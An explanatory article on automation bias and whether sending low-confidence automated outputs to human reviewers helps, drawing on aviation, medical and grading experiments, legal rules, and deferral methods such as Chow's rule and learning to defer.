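# Does sending uncertain automated outputs to human reviewers reduce automation bias?

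## What are automation bias and routing to human review?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output instead of checking it against other available information. It occurs among people who use software that recommends, warns or classifies, such as pilots with flight computers, doctors with diagnostic programs, and relief workers with damage maps computer-generated from satellite images. Following the software usually does no harm because the software is usually right. It does harm when the software is wrong and a person accepts a mistake they could have caught.

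Routing to human review is a common remedy. The software gives each output a confidence score, which estimates how likely the output is to be correct, and sends the case to a person when the score falls below a threshold. Engineers also call this deferral, and the deferral rate is the share of all cases that go to people. Routing is appealing because human attention is scarce and the doubtful cases seem the best use of it. It is hard to say whether routing makes people less likely to follow wrong outputs, partly because "human review" can refer to several different designs, and partly because "reduces automation bias" can mean at least three things.

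### Two kinds of error

A commission error is acting on a wrong automated output. For example, a driver follows a navigation app's instruction to turn into a one-way street, despite a no-entry sign in plain view. An omission error is missing a problem because the automated system did not report it. For example, a job applicant skips proofreading because the spelling checker underlined nothing, and sends off an application for the post of "office manger".

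Both terms come from aviation research of the 1990s, much of it by the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka with NASA's Ames Research Center. Airlines and regulators had automated the cockpit largely to reduce human error, but Mosier and Skitka suspected that automation also led to new errors. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes an early experiment by Mosier in which an automated checklist advised pilots, during a simulated engine fire, to shut down the engine that was not burning. Most of the pilots followed the advice even though cockpit indicators contradicted it. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of computerised aircraft and gave the definition that later researchers still quote: errors that come from using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and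 processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut, so on this view pilots follow the computer to save effort, not because they particularly trust it.

Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA on five studies, describes a cleaner test with 80 students. They tracked a target with a joystick, watched gauges and reported waypoints on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka told this half that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and other instruments never were. These students still followed most of the aid's false instructions, despite contrary gauge readings that they knew to be more reliable.

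Automation bias is distinct from complacency and over-reliance. Complacency is a failure of monitoring, in which a person overseeing an automated process notices fewer malfunctions than someone doing the same task by hand. Over-reliance is a broader term for following a system when it is wrong. Its opposite, under-reliance, is rejecting a system when it is right, as when a driver ignores a correct warning of a traffic jam. In a 1997 review of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance "misuse" and under-reliance "disuse". A remedy for either can worsen the other, so an experiment should count both the wrong outputs people accepted and the correct ones they rejected.

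"Over-reliance" is also a slightly loaded word. Alberdi et al. (2009) warned that it suggests the user's attitude is at fault and makes more training seem the natural remedy, although several other mechanisms can produce the same error. Here the word refers only to what the person did, whatever the cause.

### When is following a machine a bias?

Jovchevski and colleagues state explicitly that accepting a wrong output counts as automation bias only if the person had access to evidence against it, a condition the early experiments had built in. Under their definition, evidence that exists somewhere in the system is accessible only if someone trained for the role, making a proper effort, could have recognised that it contradicted the machine.

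Suppose an earthquake collapses the ground floor of a house but leaves the roof looking whole from above. Software that reads satellite images labels the house "undamaged", and a reviewer accepts the label. This is automation bias if the reviewer could have opened a street-level photograph with one click, but only a mistake if the satellite image was all they had. Jovchevski and colleagues also exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload, so a reviewer with three seconds per house is overloaded rather than biased in their sense. A routing design that sends people fewer cases may therefore reduce errors just by giving them time to look, which would be a real benefit even if they were just as inclined to follow the machine.

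Jovchevski and colleagues mainly add a distinction between weak and strong automation bias. A reviewer shows the weak form by accepting "undamaged" without opening the photograph, and the strong form by accepting it even after opening the photograph and seeing the collapsed floor. They regard the weak form as close to negligence, and it fits Mosier and Skitka's account of saved effort. For the strong form, they turn to a rival explanation, overtrust, in which people trust a system more than its performance warrants.

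Skitka's data do not fit well with overtrust as a general explanation. The students estimated the aid's accuracy at roughly 80 percent when it was actually 94 percent, yet they still followed its false instructions. This does not rule out overtrust in other settings, but it suggests that underestimating a system's accuracy does little to protect people from following its errors.

Jovchevski and colleagues consider a fair objection to the strong form. A reviewer who is unsure, and who knows that the system has a good record, may be quite rational to defer to it, so it is unclear why deferring would be biased. They answer that how well trust is calibrated depends on what the system can actually do, not on the reviewer's self-confidence. They imagine a loan officer who thinks an applicant with irregular earnings is probably creditworthy, but is not confident. An AI scoring system marks the applicant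 as high-risk. The officer knows that the system's data contain too few people with such earnings, but defers anyway because the system is generally accurate. They argue that if the decision proves wrong, it was biased.

The example is persuasive because the officer had a specific reason to doubt the machine about this applicant. Without that reason, the answer looks weaker. Two experts who abandon their own judgement for the machine's may be following the same sensible policy, even if one corrects an error and the other, by bad luck, makes one. Information about the particular case would separate good deference from bad, and a confidence score is an attempt to supply it. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an earlier review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey as saying that automation bias tends to rise when users get no case-by-case information about confidence, and when the system recommends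 a specific action instead of only supporting the analysis.

In theory, the weak and strong forms also need different remedies. A mark that prompts the reviewer to open the photograph should help against the weak form. It should help less against the strong form, in which the reviewer has already looked at the photograph and deferred to the automated output.

### Three arrangements that go by the name of human review

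Suppose the software gives the label "undamaged" a confidence score of 0.62, and the threshold is 0.80. What happens next depends on the design.

Under **selective automation**, the system decides high-confidence cases alone and people decide the rest. The house goes to a reviewer, who studies the satellite image and the photograph, sees the collapsed floor and enters "damaged". Designs differ on whether the reviewer also sees the software's guess. If the score had been 0.93, the software's label would have gone onto the map without human review, and a rescue team using the map would have driven past the house.

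**Withholding** keeps a person in charge of every case but hides the system's output when the system is uncertain. With a score of 0.62, the reviewer gets the image and the photograph but no label, and so has to form a judgement from scratch. With a score of 0.93, the reviewer sees the label "undamaged" and is as free to follow it as before.

In the third arrangement, **flagging**, people again decide every case but see every output. The label "undamaged" appears whether the confidence score is 0.62 or 0.93, but at 0.62 it also carries a mark, perhaps an amber border, to prompt a closer check. Flagging can itself lead to omission errors. A reviewer who learns that amber means "look carefully" may also learn that no amber means "no need to", and then miss the collapsed floor because the output had no mark.

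All three designs route by confidence, so none of them catches a confident error, which is a wrong output with a high score. Better calibration, meaning a closer match between confidence scores and how often outputs are correct, makes the number of such errors easier to predict but does not remove them. Even if a system is perfectly calibrated, one in ten of the labels with a score of 0.90 is wrong. With selective automation nobody reviews these errors, whereas with withholding or flagging a person still sees them, though with the machine's label shown alongside without any warning.

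### Three meanings of "reduces automation bias"

The claim that routing reduces automation bias may mean that fewer wrong outputs reach people, that people get better at resisting the wrong outputs they see, or that final decisions become more accurate. Only the second would change the tendency that Mosier and Skitka described, while the first would give people fewer chances to act on it. The third matters to the people affected by the decisions, but it depends on much besides bias.

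An invented example shows how much the three can differ. Software labels 1,000 houses as damaged or undamaged and gets 100 wrong. Of those errors, 60 are among the 200 least confident labels, and the other 40 are among the more confident ones. At first, reviewers see every label without a confidence score, accept 60 percent of the wrong labels and never overturn a right one, which leaves 60 mistakes on the final map. Suppose that reviewers who judge the 200 uncertain houses without seeing a label get a quarter of them, or 50 houses, wrong. Under flagging, suppose that reviewers accept only 30 percent of the wrong flagged labels, treat unflagged labels as before, and become suspicious enough to overturn 28 flagged labels that were right.

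| Design | Wrong labels that reviewers see | Wrong labels that reviewers accept | Mistakes on the final map |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labels shown, no scores | 100 | 60 (60%) | 60 |
| Selective automation, no label shown on routed cases | 0 | none to accept | 90 (40 unseen, 50 by reviewers) |
| Withholding | 40 | 24 (60%) | 74 (24 accepted, 50 by reviewers) |
| Flagging | 100 | 42 (42%) | 70 (42 accepted, 28 right labels overturned) |

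With these figures, all three designs produce a worse map than the plain system, though each could be advertised as a cure for automation bias. Selective automation shows reviewers no wrong labels, and withholding cuts the number they see by more than half. Flagging doesn't change how many wrong labels reviewers see, but it makes reviewers more resistant to them.

Other figures would reverse the result. Withholding leaves 24 accepted errors plus any that reviewers make alone, so it beats the starting position if they mislabel fewer than 18 percent of the uncertain houses. Selective automation leaves 40 errors that nobody sees, so reviewers' error rate must be under 10 percent. But they look at only a fifth of the houses, and a relief agency short of staff might well accept a few more mistakes in return. Flagging comes out ahead if reviewers overturn fewer than 18 correct labels. The result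 therefore depends heavily on how accurately people label the uncertain houses without help, which is separate from automation bias.

Accuracy can also rise while automation bias gets worse. In Skitka's experiment, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with about 84 for students without it. But the students with the aid missed far more of the six events that it failed to announce. The experiment compared having an aid with having none, not one form of routing with another, but the same thing can happen whenever a system becomes more accurate. There are fewer mistakes in total, but a growing share of them are ones that a person approved without checking properly.

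Resistance is the hardest of the three to measure. Researchers can observe it only on wrong outputs that people see, and routing changes which ones they see. Once uncertain labels are withheld, the wrong labels still on the screen are all confident errors. If these are also harder for people to spot, reviewers will accept a larger share of the wrong labels they see than before, and will look more biased even though they haven't changed. A fair comparison has to use the same wrong outputs with and without routing.

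### Why the law has an interest

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency" to over-rely on it, which the Act calls automation bias (European Commission, *Article 14*). The rule does not apply yet, because in July 2026 the EU postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as employment and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the safety laws listed in Annex I. The rule also demands only awareness, and Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, object that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. In the United States, federal agencies must apply extra safeguards when an AI output is "a principal basis" for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety, and human review has been used to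 argue that a tool does not need them. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) counted 46 active tools that were presumed to fall into this high-impact category but that the Department of Homeland Security had removed from it, mostly on the ground that they only supported decisions. For one of them, which extracts addresses for immigration officers, the department added that officers "review and validate the AI-driven outputs" before they act. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, calls this reasoning a fallacy because nobody can review an output independently after seeing it. That is too sweeping, since reviewers do overturn some wrong outputs, but the department's argument does assume that review is independent. Kupor (2026), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, a memorandum from the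 director of the government's personnel office, sets a stricter test for hiring. If officials merely ratify what the AI produced without examining the underlying record, the output remains a principal basis for the decision, even if a review step appears on paper.

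## How often do people follow wrong automated outputs?

Experiments have produced rates from about 7 percent to about 65 percent, partly because researchers counted different things. They otherwise used similar methods, mixing wrong outputs with right ones, giving people another way to check them, and recording how often people followed the outputs.

### Simulated cockpits

Skitka, Mosier and their NASA colleague Mark Burdick published the experiment with 80 students in 1999. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) called it the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer aid.

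The aid failed on 12 of 100 events. It gave false instructions on six of them, and students followed an average of 3.92, or 65 percent. Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six, and only one followed none. On the other six events, the aid gave no alert, and students missed an average of 2.44, or 41 percent. Skitka reports that students who worked without an aid missed 3 percent of the same events.

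That comparison makes the omission figure the stronger evidence. The 65 percent figure has no such baseline, because people working without the aid had no false instructions from it to follow.

The aid doesn't seem to have freed up the students' attention. Those who had it tracked the target no better than the others and found the task just as hard. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and waypoints followed more false instructions (a correlation of 0.66, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Students who thought that the aid gave more false instructions followed fewer of them (−0.44). Skitka describes the opposite relationship in the written summary, but the table shows a negative sign. The group as a whole still followed the aid even though they underestimated it.

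Aviation Today describes a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which virtually all of the professional pilots shut down an engine because of a false fire message, although the researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire. Afterwards the pilots said that the message alone would not justify a shutdown. In another team's experiment, 75 percent of crews with an automated checklist wrongly shut down an engine, but so did 25 percent of pilots with a paper one, so a fair number of errors had nothing to do with automation.

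Skitka also tested some remedies in a second experiment, with 144 students who worked alone or in pairs. The students followed 54 percent of the false instructions (commission errors) and missed 31 percent of the events that the aid failed to announce (omission errors). Adding a second crew member, adding the word "Verify" to every instruction, and telling students during training that they must verify all made no difference. Only teaching students about the two kinds of error helped. It cut the share of false instructions they followed to 43 percent, from 64 percent after ordinary training, but did not reduce omission errors.

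The failure of "Verify" doesn't show that flagging uncertain outputs would fail. The word appeared on both right and wrong instructions, so it didn't help students choose which ones to check. A flag that appears only on uncertain outputs would at least help them choose.

### Counting changed minds

Medical researchers often use a stricter measure called the negative consultation, in which a doctor makes a correct judgement, sees a wrong automated output and switches to it. This measure leaves out mistakes the doctor would have made anyway. Goddard and colleagues proposed it in a 2012 review of automation bias in health care. Rates ran from 6 to 11 percent across the medical fields in that review, according to Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026).

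Rosbach and colleagues found a similar rate in pathology. They asked 28 trained specialists to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then to do so again two weeks later with an AI system's estimates shown. The specialists did better overall with the AI, but in about 7 percent of cases they replaced a correct first estimate with a wrong one after seeing a wrong AI estimate. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since people who judge the same image twice often give slightly different numbers, and no group repeated the task without AI for comparison.

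A rate of 7 percent may reflect much the same behaviour as Skitka's 65 percent, because a rate per case also depends on how often the software is wrong. Suppose that software mislabels 10 of 100 X-rays. A doctor working alone would have read 8 of those 10 correctly, but switches to the software's answer on 6 of the 8. These switches from a right answer to a wrong one, called negative consultations, occur in only 6 percent of all cases, yet the doctor has abandoned 75 percent of the correct readings on the mislabelled X-rays. If the software mislabelled 20 X-rays and the doctor behaved in the same way, negative consultations would rise to 12 percent of all cases, while the share of correct readings abandoned would stay at 75 percent.

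Rosbach and colleagues also cite a pooled estimate from several medical studies, which they credit to Lyell and Coiera (2017). In that estimate, wrong output from decision-support software made an incorrect clinical judgement 26 percent more likely. If doctors would get 20 of 100 such cases wrong by themselves, they would get about 25 wrong after seeing the wrong output.

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far people move towards the machine. The usual formula is the weight of advice:

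weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI estimate − first estimate)

A pathologist who first says 40 percent, sees an AI estimate of 60 and settles on 50 has moved halfway towards the AI's estimate, which is a weight of 0.5. A person who ignores the AI scores 0, and one who adopts its figure scores 1. People typically move about 30 percent of the way towards advice, while general practitioners in one study of cancer risk moved 54 percent of the way towards an AI's estimate. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the AI's figure influenced the final answer nearly as much as the specialist's own first estimate. These scores do not by themselves show bias, because it is sensible to meet an independent and equally good adviser halfway, and the formula gives the same score whether the advice was right or wrong.

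*Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a machine had misread as showing atrial fibrillation, a type of irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in 10 percent of cases patients got heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners they did not need.

### Doctors and wrong suggestions

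The largest falls in accuracy come from a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning. The researchers showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. They had simulated the AI, making its first 10 ratings right and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, used real mistakes made by commercial software. An aneurysm is a bulge in an artery, and the software marks possible ones on brain scans. Nine radiologists read 20 scans twice, once with the marks and once without, at least four weeks apart. In ten of the scans, the software had marked something harmless, such as a loop in a blood vessel. The radiologists rated each artery on a four-point scale from "certainly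 not present" to "certainly present".

| Experience of radiologists | Dratsch: correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Dratsch: correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong | Kim: harmless spots rated "certainly not present" without AI | Kim: same spots with a false AI mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Middle | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Most | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

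The mammogram figures compare radiologists' scores with right and wrong suggestions, so the 60-point fall among the least experienced combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. It does not show that they would have scored 80 percent alone. The aneurysm study includes an unaided reading for comparison, but it had only three radiologists in each group, so the finding that very experienced readers were unaffected rests on 30 ratings.

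Kim and colleagues also show why a hospital might accept some automation bias. The least experienced readers found 69 percent of the real aneurysms without the software and all of them with it. But with the software, they also recommended a follow-up scan for 21 of the harmless spots instead of 9. Missing an aneurysm can be fatal, so many doctors would accept the extra follow-up scans.

Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a bad model in a much larger experiment, published in JAMA in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers asked 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states to diagnose pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease in nine written cases of acute respiratory failure. About half saw explanations alongside the AI's predictions. With a standard model and explanations, accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above the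 clinicians' baseline, according to pslhub's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023). With a systematically biased model, it fell by 11.3 points, and explanations did not reverse the drop.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the biased model's explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. These should have alerted clinicians to the bias, but an explanation can only help if the clinician looks at it, sees that the reason is poor, and trusts that judgement over the prediction.

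*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study of people who read X-ray images, found a smaller effect. Participants diagnosed each image before and after seeing the AI's feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. Students' accuracy rose about as much when the AI was right (13.0 points) but fell twice as much when it was wrong (9.6). Giving a diagnosis first may have made participants harder to mislead, but the study did not test this against a group that skipped that step.

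There is less evidence on doctors who get wrong answers from language models. Sánchez cites a trial in which physicians trained in AI literacy were still misled by a model's errors. Sánchez also warns that the evidence of harm across this body of research comes from single studies or weakly designed ones, and does not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

### Why the rates differ

People seem to catch fewest errors when errors are rare. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a 2019 paper, puts the risk highest for clinicians who use a generally reliable system, have several tasks at once and are near the end of a shift. Routing uncertain outputs elsewhere makes the remaining ones more reliable, which may encourage people to check them less. But frequent errors don't always make people vigilant. Almost a third of the last 40 suggestions in the mammogram experiment were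 wrong, and the less experienced radiologists still got most of those cases wrong.

The effort of checking an output may also matter. Early work linked automation bias to juggling several tasks, as the students in Skitka's study were doing. Later researchers also found it in people with only one task, and Rosbach and colleagues note the suggestion that the difficulty of verifying an output may itself be a cause. It can't be the only cause, because Skitka's students showed the bias even though they only had to look at a gauge on the same screen to check.

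Experience helped in most of the medical studies. Wrong mammogram suggestions reduced accuracy least among the most experienced radiologists, though even the best group got fewer than half of its ratings right after a wrong suggestion. Pathologists with more experience relied less on the AI. In aviation, however, Mosier and colleagues found that more experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors. Perhaps radiologists learn from experience to form their own opinion of a scan, which they can compare with the machine's, while pilots who fly for years with a dependable computer mostly learn to trust it.

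The pathologists who were more confident in their first, unaided estimates relied less on the AI. But when they felt confident during the assisted round, they tended to have relied on it more. This may be because agreeing with the AI is itself reassuring. If so, a reviewer's confidence after seeing an output is poor evidence that the reviewer checked it.

Rosbach and colleagues gave pathologists a time limit on half of the images. The pathologists abandoned correct estimates no more often under the limit, but they relied on the AI more and made larger mistakes. Earlier experiments gave mixed results on whether time pressure makes people rely on automation more or less.

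### What makes an output look authoritative?

Skitka and colleagues thought that saving effort only partly explains why people follow wrong automated outputs. Aviation Today lists several other explanations they offered, including that people slack off when they share a task with a computer, as they do in groups, and that people obey a computer as they would an authority. Their experiment could not test the authority explanation because all the false instructions came from a machine. A proper test would compare how people respond to the same wrong answer from a machine and from a person.

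*Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment by Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos with more than 1,300 teachers in Greece. Each teacher graded a piece of student work that came with a checklist of its correct and incorrect parts and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The suggested mark was always wrong, because the work deserved either an 8 or a 2. The researchers told some teachers that an AI system had given the mark and others that a colleague had.

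When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from AI gave final grades 22 percent further from the correct one than teachers who thought it came from a colleague. When the mark was too generous, the AI label made no detectable difference. Teachers saw the harsh AI as capable and responsible, and these impressions accounted for more than half of the effect.

The same teachers rated AI as less fair and less competent overall than a colleague. Most did not want to use it for grading, yet their stated distrust did not make them check harder. The effect was strongest among younger, more educated and more tech-confident teachers, the ones a school might well have picked to review AI output. Because the experiment compared AI with a colleague, it shows how much extra deference the AI label produced, but not how much the teachers would have erred with no suggested mark.

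Authority can also lead reviewers to follow outputs they doubt. Two of the radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel obliged to follow up a spot the software had marked, even if they doubted it, because of the legal consequences of being wrong. Another said that referring doctors get nervous about AI findings and want radiologists to justify disagreeing with the software. A reviewer in this position could recognize that an output is wrong and still act on it, and a better confidence score would not remove the legal worry.

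A language model's fluent, confident prose could plausibly make a wrong answer more persuasive, but Sánchez notes that researchers have not tested this effect.

A recent military case shows how an AI output can come to look like an official document. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, reported that American forces had prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring because of a report that it carried parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had asked a chatbot to analyse the ship's manifest, and it wrongly concluded that the parts were on board. According to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), which quotes their article at length, the analyst then used AI again to write up the finding as a standard intelligence report and sent it up the chain of command.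 Officials did not examine the report properly until just before the planned operation, when they found that AI had helped to produce it and called the operation off.

The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that the account rests on four anonymous sources and does not say what the ship was really carrying. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, says the case looks like a textbook example of automation bias, but acknowledges that nobody has explained exactly how the analyst used the chatbot or how officials found the mistake. The label is therefore premature. By Jovchevski and colleagues' definition, it would apply if the analyst had contrary evidence within reach and did not use it, which may well be true but is not publicly known. The sources do indicate that a human check caught the mistake after earlier readers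 had acted on the report.

### When people follow the machine too little

Other experiments found that people relied on AI sensibly or too little. In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers asked 132 online participants to identify things such as a bear or a clock in 256 distorted pictures. For three quarters of the pictures, participants also saw an AI classifier's guesses, shaded darker green when the classifier was more confident. The AI's help made participants more accurate even when the classifier was less accurate than they were. Their accuracy came close to a theoretical ceiling, calculated by counting a picture as correct if either the person or the AI would have got it right.

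Tejeda Lemus and colleagues concluded that there was no automation bias, but their test was lenient. They compared participants with someone who accepts every AI answer, and a person could follow many wrong answers and still do better than that. Participants' closeness to the ceiling is better evidence for the conclusion. The researchers suggest that participants did well because they were experts at recognising ordinary objects, had to state how confident they were, and learned the right answer after every picture. Few professional reviewers get that kind of feedback. A radiologist may wait months to find out whether a marked spot was an aneurysm, or never find out.

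Doctors can also fail to use good advice. In a randomized trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians scored 76 percent on diagnostic reasoning with access to GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 92 percent, so the physicians must have disregarded many good answers or never asked for them.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed evidence of under-reliance. The researchers recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients, with or without an AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI gave a probability for each disease. Its predictions were more accurate than those of 78 percent of the radiologists, measured against the combined opinion of five specialists, but seeing them did not improve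 the radiologists' performance on average.

To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with someone who combines evidence correctly under the rules of probability. Slightly simplified, their model is:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

For a perfect reasoner, b and d both equal 1. Agarwal and colleagues define automation bias as b greater than d, where the person gives the AI too much weight relative to their own reading, and call the opposite "automation neglect". Suppose a radiologist thinks the odds of pneumonia are 1 to 4, and the AI gives an output that is nine times as likely for a patient with pneumonia as for one without. If the radiologist's reading and the AI's output are independent, the odds should become 9 to 4, or a probability of 69 percent. A radiologist with b = 0.5 and d = 1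 would arrive at only 43 percent.

The radiologists in the experiment showed automation neglect, meaning they gave the AI's opinion too little weight. They also mistakenly treated that opinion as independent of their own, although both were based on the same X-ray. If a shadow near the heart misleads both the radiologist and the AI, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems. In the model, automation neglect alone only wastes some of the AI's benefit, and its help would still improve diagnoses, but counting the same evidence twice can make a radiologist worse off with the AI than without it.

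This finding conflicts less with the mammogram experiment than it first appears to. Agarwal and colleagues measured how much weight radiologists gave AI predictions overall, while Dratsch and colleagues tested what happened when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Someone can rely too little on AI overall and still follow some of its wrong suggestions. The format of the AI's output may also matter. Agarwal's radiologists saw probabilities, and the participants who sorted distorted pictures saw the AI's confidence shown in colour, so both groups had information about how much to trust the AI in each case. That fits Parasuraman and Manzey's view that such information reduces automation bias, although these two experiments differed from the others in many other ways.

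Agarwal and colleagues' average combined cases in which AI predictions helped with cases in which they did harm. The predictions improved radiologists' diagnoses when the AI was very confident and made them worse when it was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure but harmed the diagnoses of those who were already confident. The researchers calculated from these results that either the radiologist or the AI should decide most cases alone, and that it was rarely best to give a case to a radiologist who could see the AI's prediction. They had not tested this division of work in a clinic, and they expected the answer to change if radiologists learned to combine the AI's predictions with their own judgment properly.

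## How does a system decide which outputs to send to a person?

Agarwal and colleagues calculated that either the radiologist or the AI should decide most cases alone. That division requires a way to sort the cases. Most systems compare a confidence score with a threshold. They differ in how engineers choose the threshold and in whether the sorting accounts for how good the reviewer is.

### Chow's rule

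The basic rule comes from C. K. Chow, who began with machines that recognise characters and set out a general theory in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose that a wrong output costs 1 and a referral to a person costs d. If the most likely label has probability p, letting it stand costs 1 − p on average, because that is how often it will be wrong. A referral costs d whatever the truth turns out to be. So the cheaper policy is:

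refer when p < 1 − d

With d = 0.2, five referrals count as much as one error, and the threshold is 0.8. If the software labels a house "undamaged" with probability 0.62, letting the label stand has an expected loss of 0.38. That is more than the 0.2 for a referral, so the house goes to a person. At 0.93 the expected loss is only 0.07, so the label stands. The decision depends only on which side of the threshold the probability falls, so 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out.

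The figure d has to account for every downside of a referral, including the reviewer's time and mistakes. If there are only two labels and d is above 0.5, the rule never refers anything, because the more likely label always has a probability of at least 0.5.

Chow's rule in this form also treats all errors as equally serious, but a relief agency would not. Suppose the agency assigns a penalty of 5 to missing a damaged house, 1 to a false alarm, and still 0.2 to a referral. By the same reasoning, the software can enter "damaged" if the probability of damage is at least 0.80, and "undamaged" if the probability of no damage is at least 0.96.

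All of this assumes that the estimated probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when they contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class as a partial fix.

### Choosing how much to keep

The value of d is hard to estimate. An organisation is more likely to know how many cases its staff can review, and engineers can then set the threshold to send them that many. Researchers call this selective classification and describe it with two quantities, both defined in *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026). Coverage is the share of cases that the system decides itself, so it equals 1 minus the deferral rate. Selective risk is the average loss on those cases, which here means their error rate. Moving the threshold traces a curve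 of selective risk against coverage.

Take the invented example of the damaged houses and make it ten times larger. Software labels 10,000 buildings and gets 1,000 of them wrong. Staff can review 2,000, so the 2,000 labels with the lowest confidence scores go to them, and these contain 600 of the errors. The software's labels stand for the other 8,000 buildings. The error rate among those falls from 10 percent to 5 percent, and 400 confident errors remain. Other thresholds might give figures like these:

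| Labels routed to people | Errors among them | Errors among the labels kept | Error rate among the labels kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 620 | 6.9% |
| 2,000 | 600 | 400 | 5% |
| 4,000 | 800 | 200 | 3.3% |

Each extra thousand reviews catches fewer errors than the last. Routing 2,000 labels at random would have caught about 200 errors, so the scores in this example are useful but far from perfect. A perfect ranking would put all 1,000 errors at the bottom, so 1,000 reviews would reach them all.

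Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure systems against that ideal. If a system is right on a share *a* of all cases and keeps a share *c*, the best accuracy it could have on the kept cases is:

1 if c ≤ a, and a ÷ c if c > a

The building software has a = 0.9 and c = 0.8, so it could in principle be right on every label it keeps. It is right on 95 percent of them, a gap of 5 points. Rabanser and Papernot trace gaps like this to five sources. Some images are too ambiguous for anyone to label with certainty. The model may be too simple to pick up distinctions in the images. Its scores may rank wrong labels above right ones. Small test samples add noise, and the rest of the gap comes from imperfect training or from conditions that have changed since.

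### Taking the reviewer into account

Of the 2,000 buildings sent to reviewers in the example, the software had labeled 1,400 correctly. If the reviewers mislabel more than 30 percent of the 2,000, the map will be less accurate than if the agency had kept the software's labels. Chow's rule can account for the reviewers' mistakes only through d, which is the same for every case.

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed a method called learning to defer, which trains a system to choose between its own answer and the person's. Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how badly the whole arrangement performs. With s = 1 for a deferred case and s = 0 for a kept one, it is:

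loss = sum over all cases of [(1 − s) × model's error + s × (person's error + γ)]

Here γ is the fixed penalty for taking up the person's time. Madras and colleagues proved that if the person has the same error on every case, their approach is equivalent to the older one with a constant penalty for each referral. The two can differ when the person is better at some cases than others. Their example is a program that detects skin cancer but is poor at recognising melanomas that lack pigment. Under Chow's rule, the program would refer these cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the program should keep them despite its uncertainty.

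When γ is zero, the best policy is to defer when the person is at least as likely to be right as the model (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026, *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*). A label with a probability of 0.62 should stand if reviewers get only 55 percent of such buildings right. A label with a probability of 0.85 should go to reviewers if a street photograph lets them get 97 percent right. So learning to defer can, in principle, send reviewers an output that an ordinary threshold of 0.8 would let through.

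A system needs a lot of data to learn which outputs to send to a person. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), some of whom work for the fraud-detection company Feedzai, point out in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* that the training set must include a human decision on every case. Fraud analysts who review perhaps 5 percent of purchases, and only the doubtful ones, don't produce such a record. The system can't easily learn from its own operation either, because nobody reviews the purchases it decides itself. Standard versions of this method also ignore workload, so an analyst who was better than the others at every kind of case would receive all the deferred ones.

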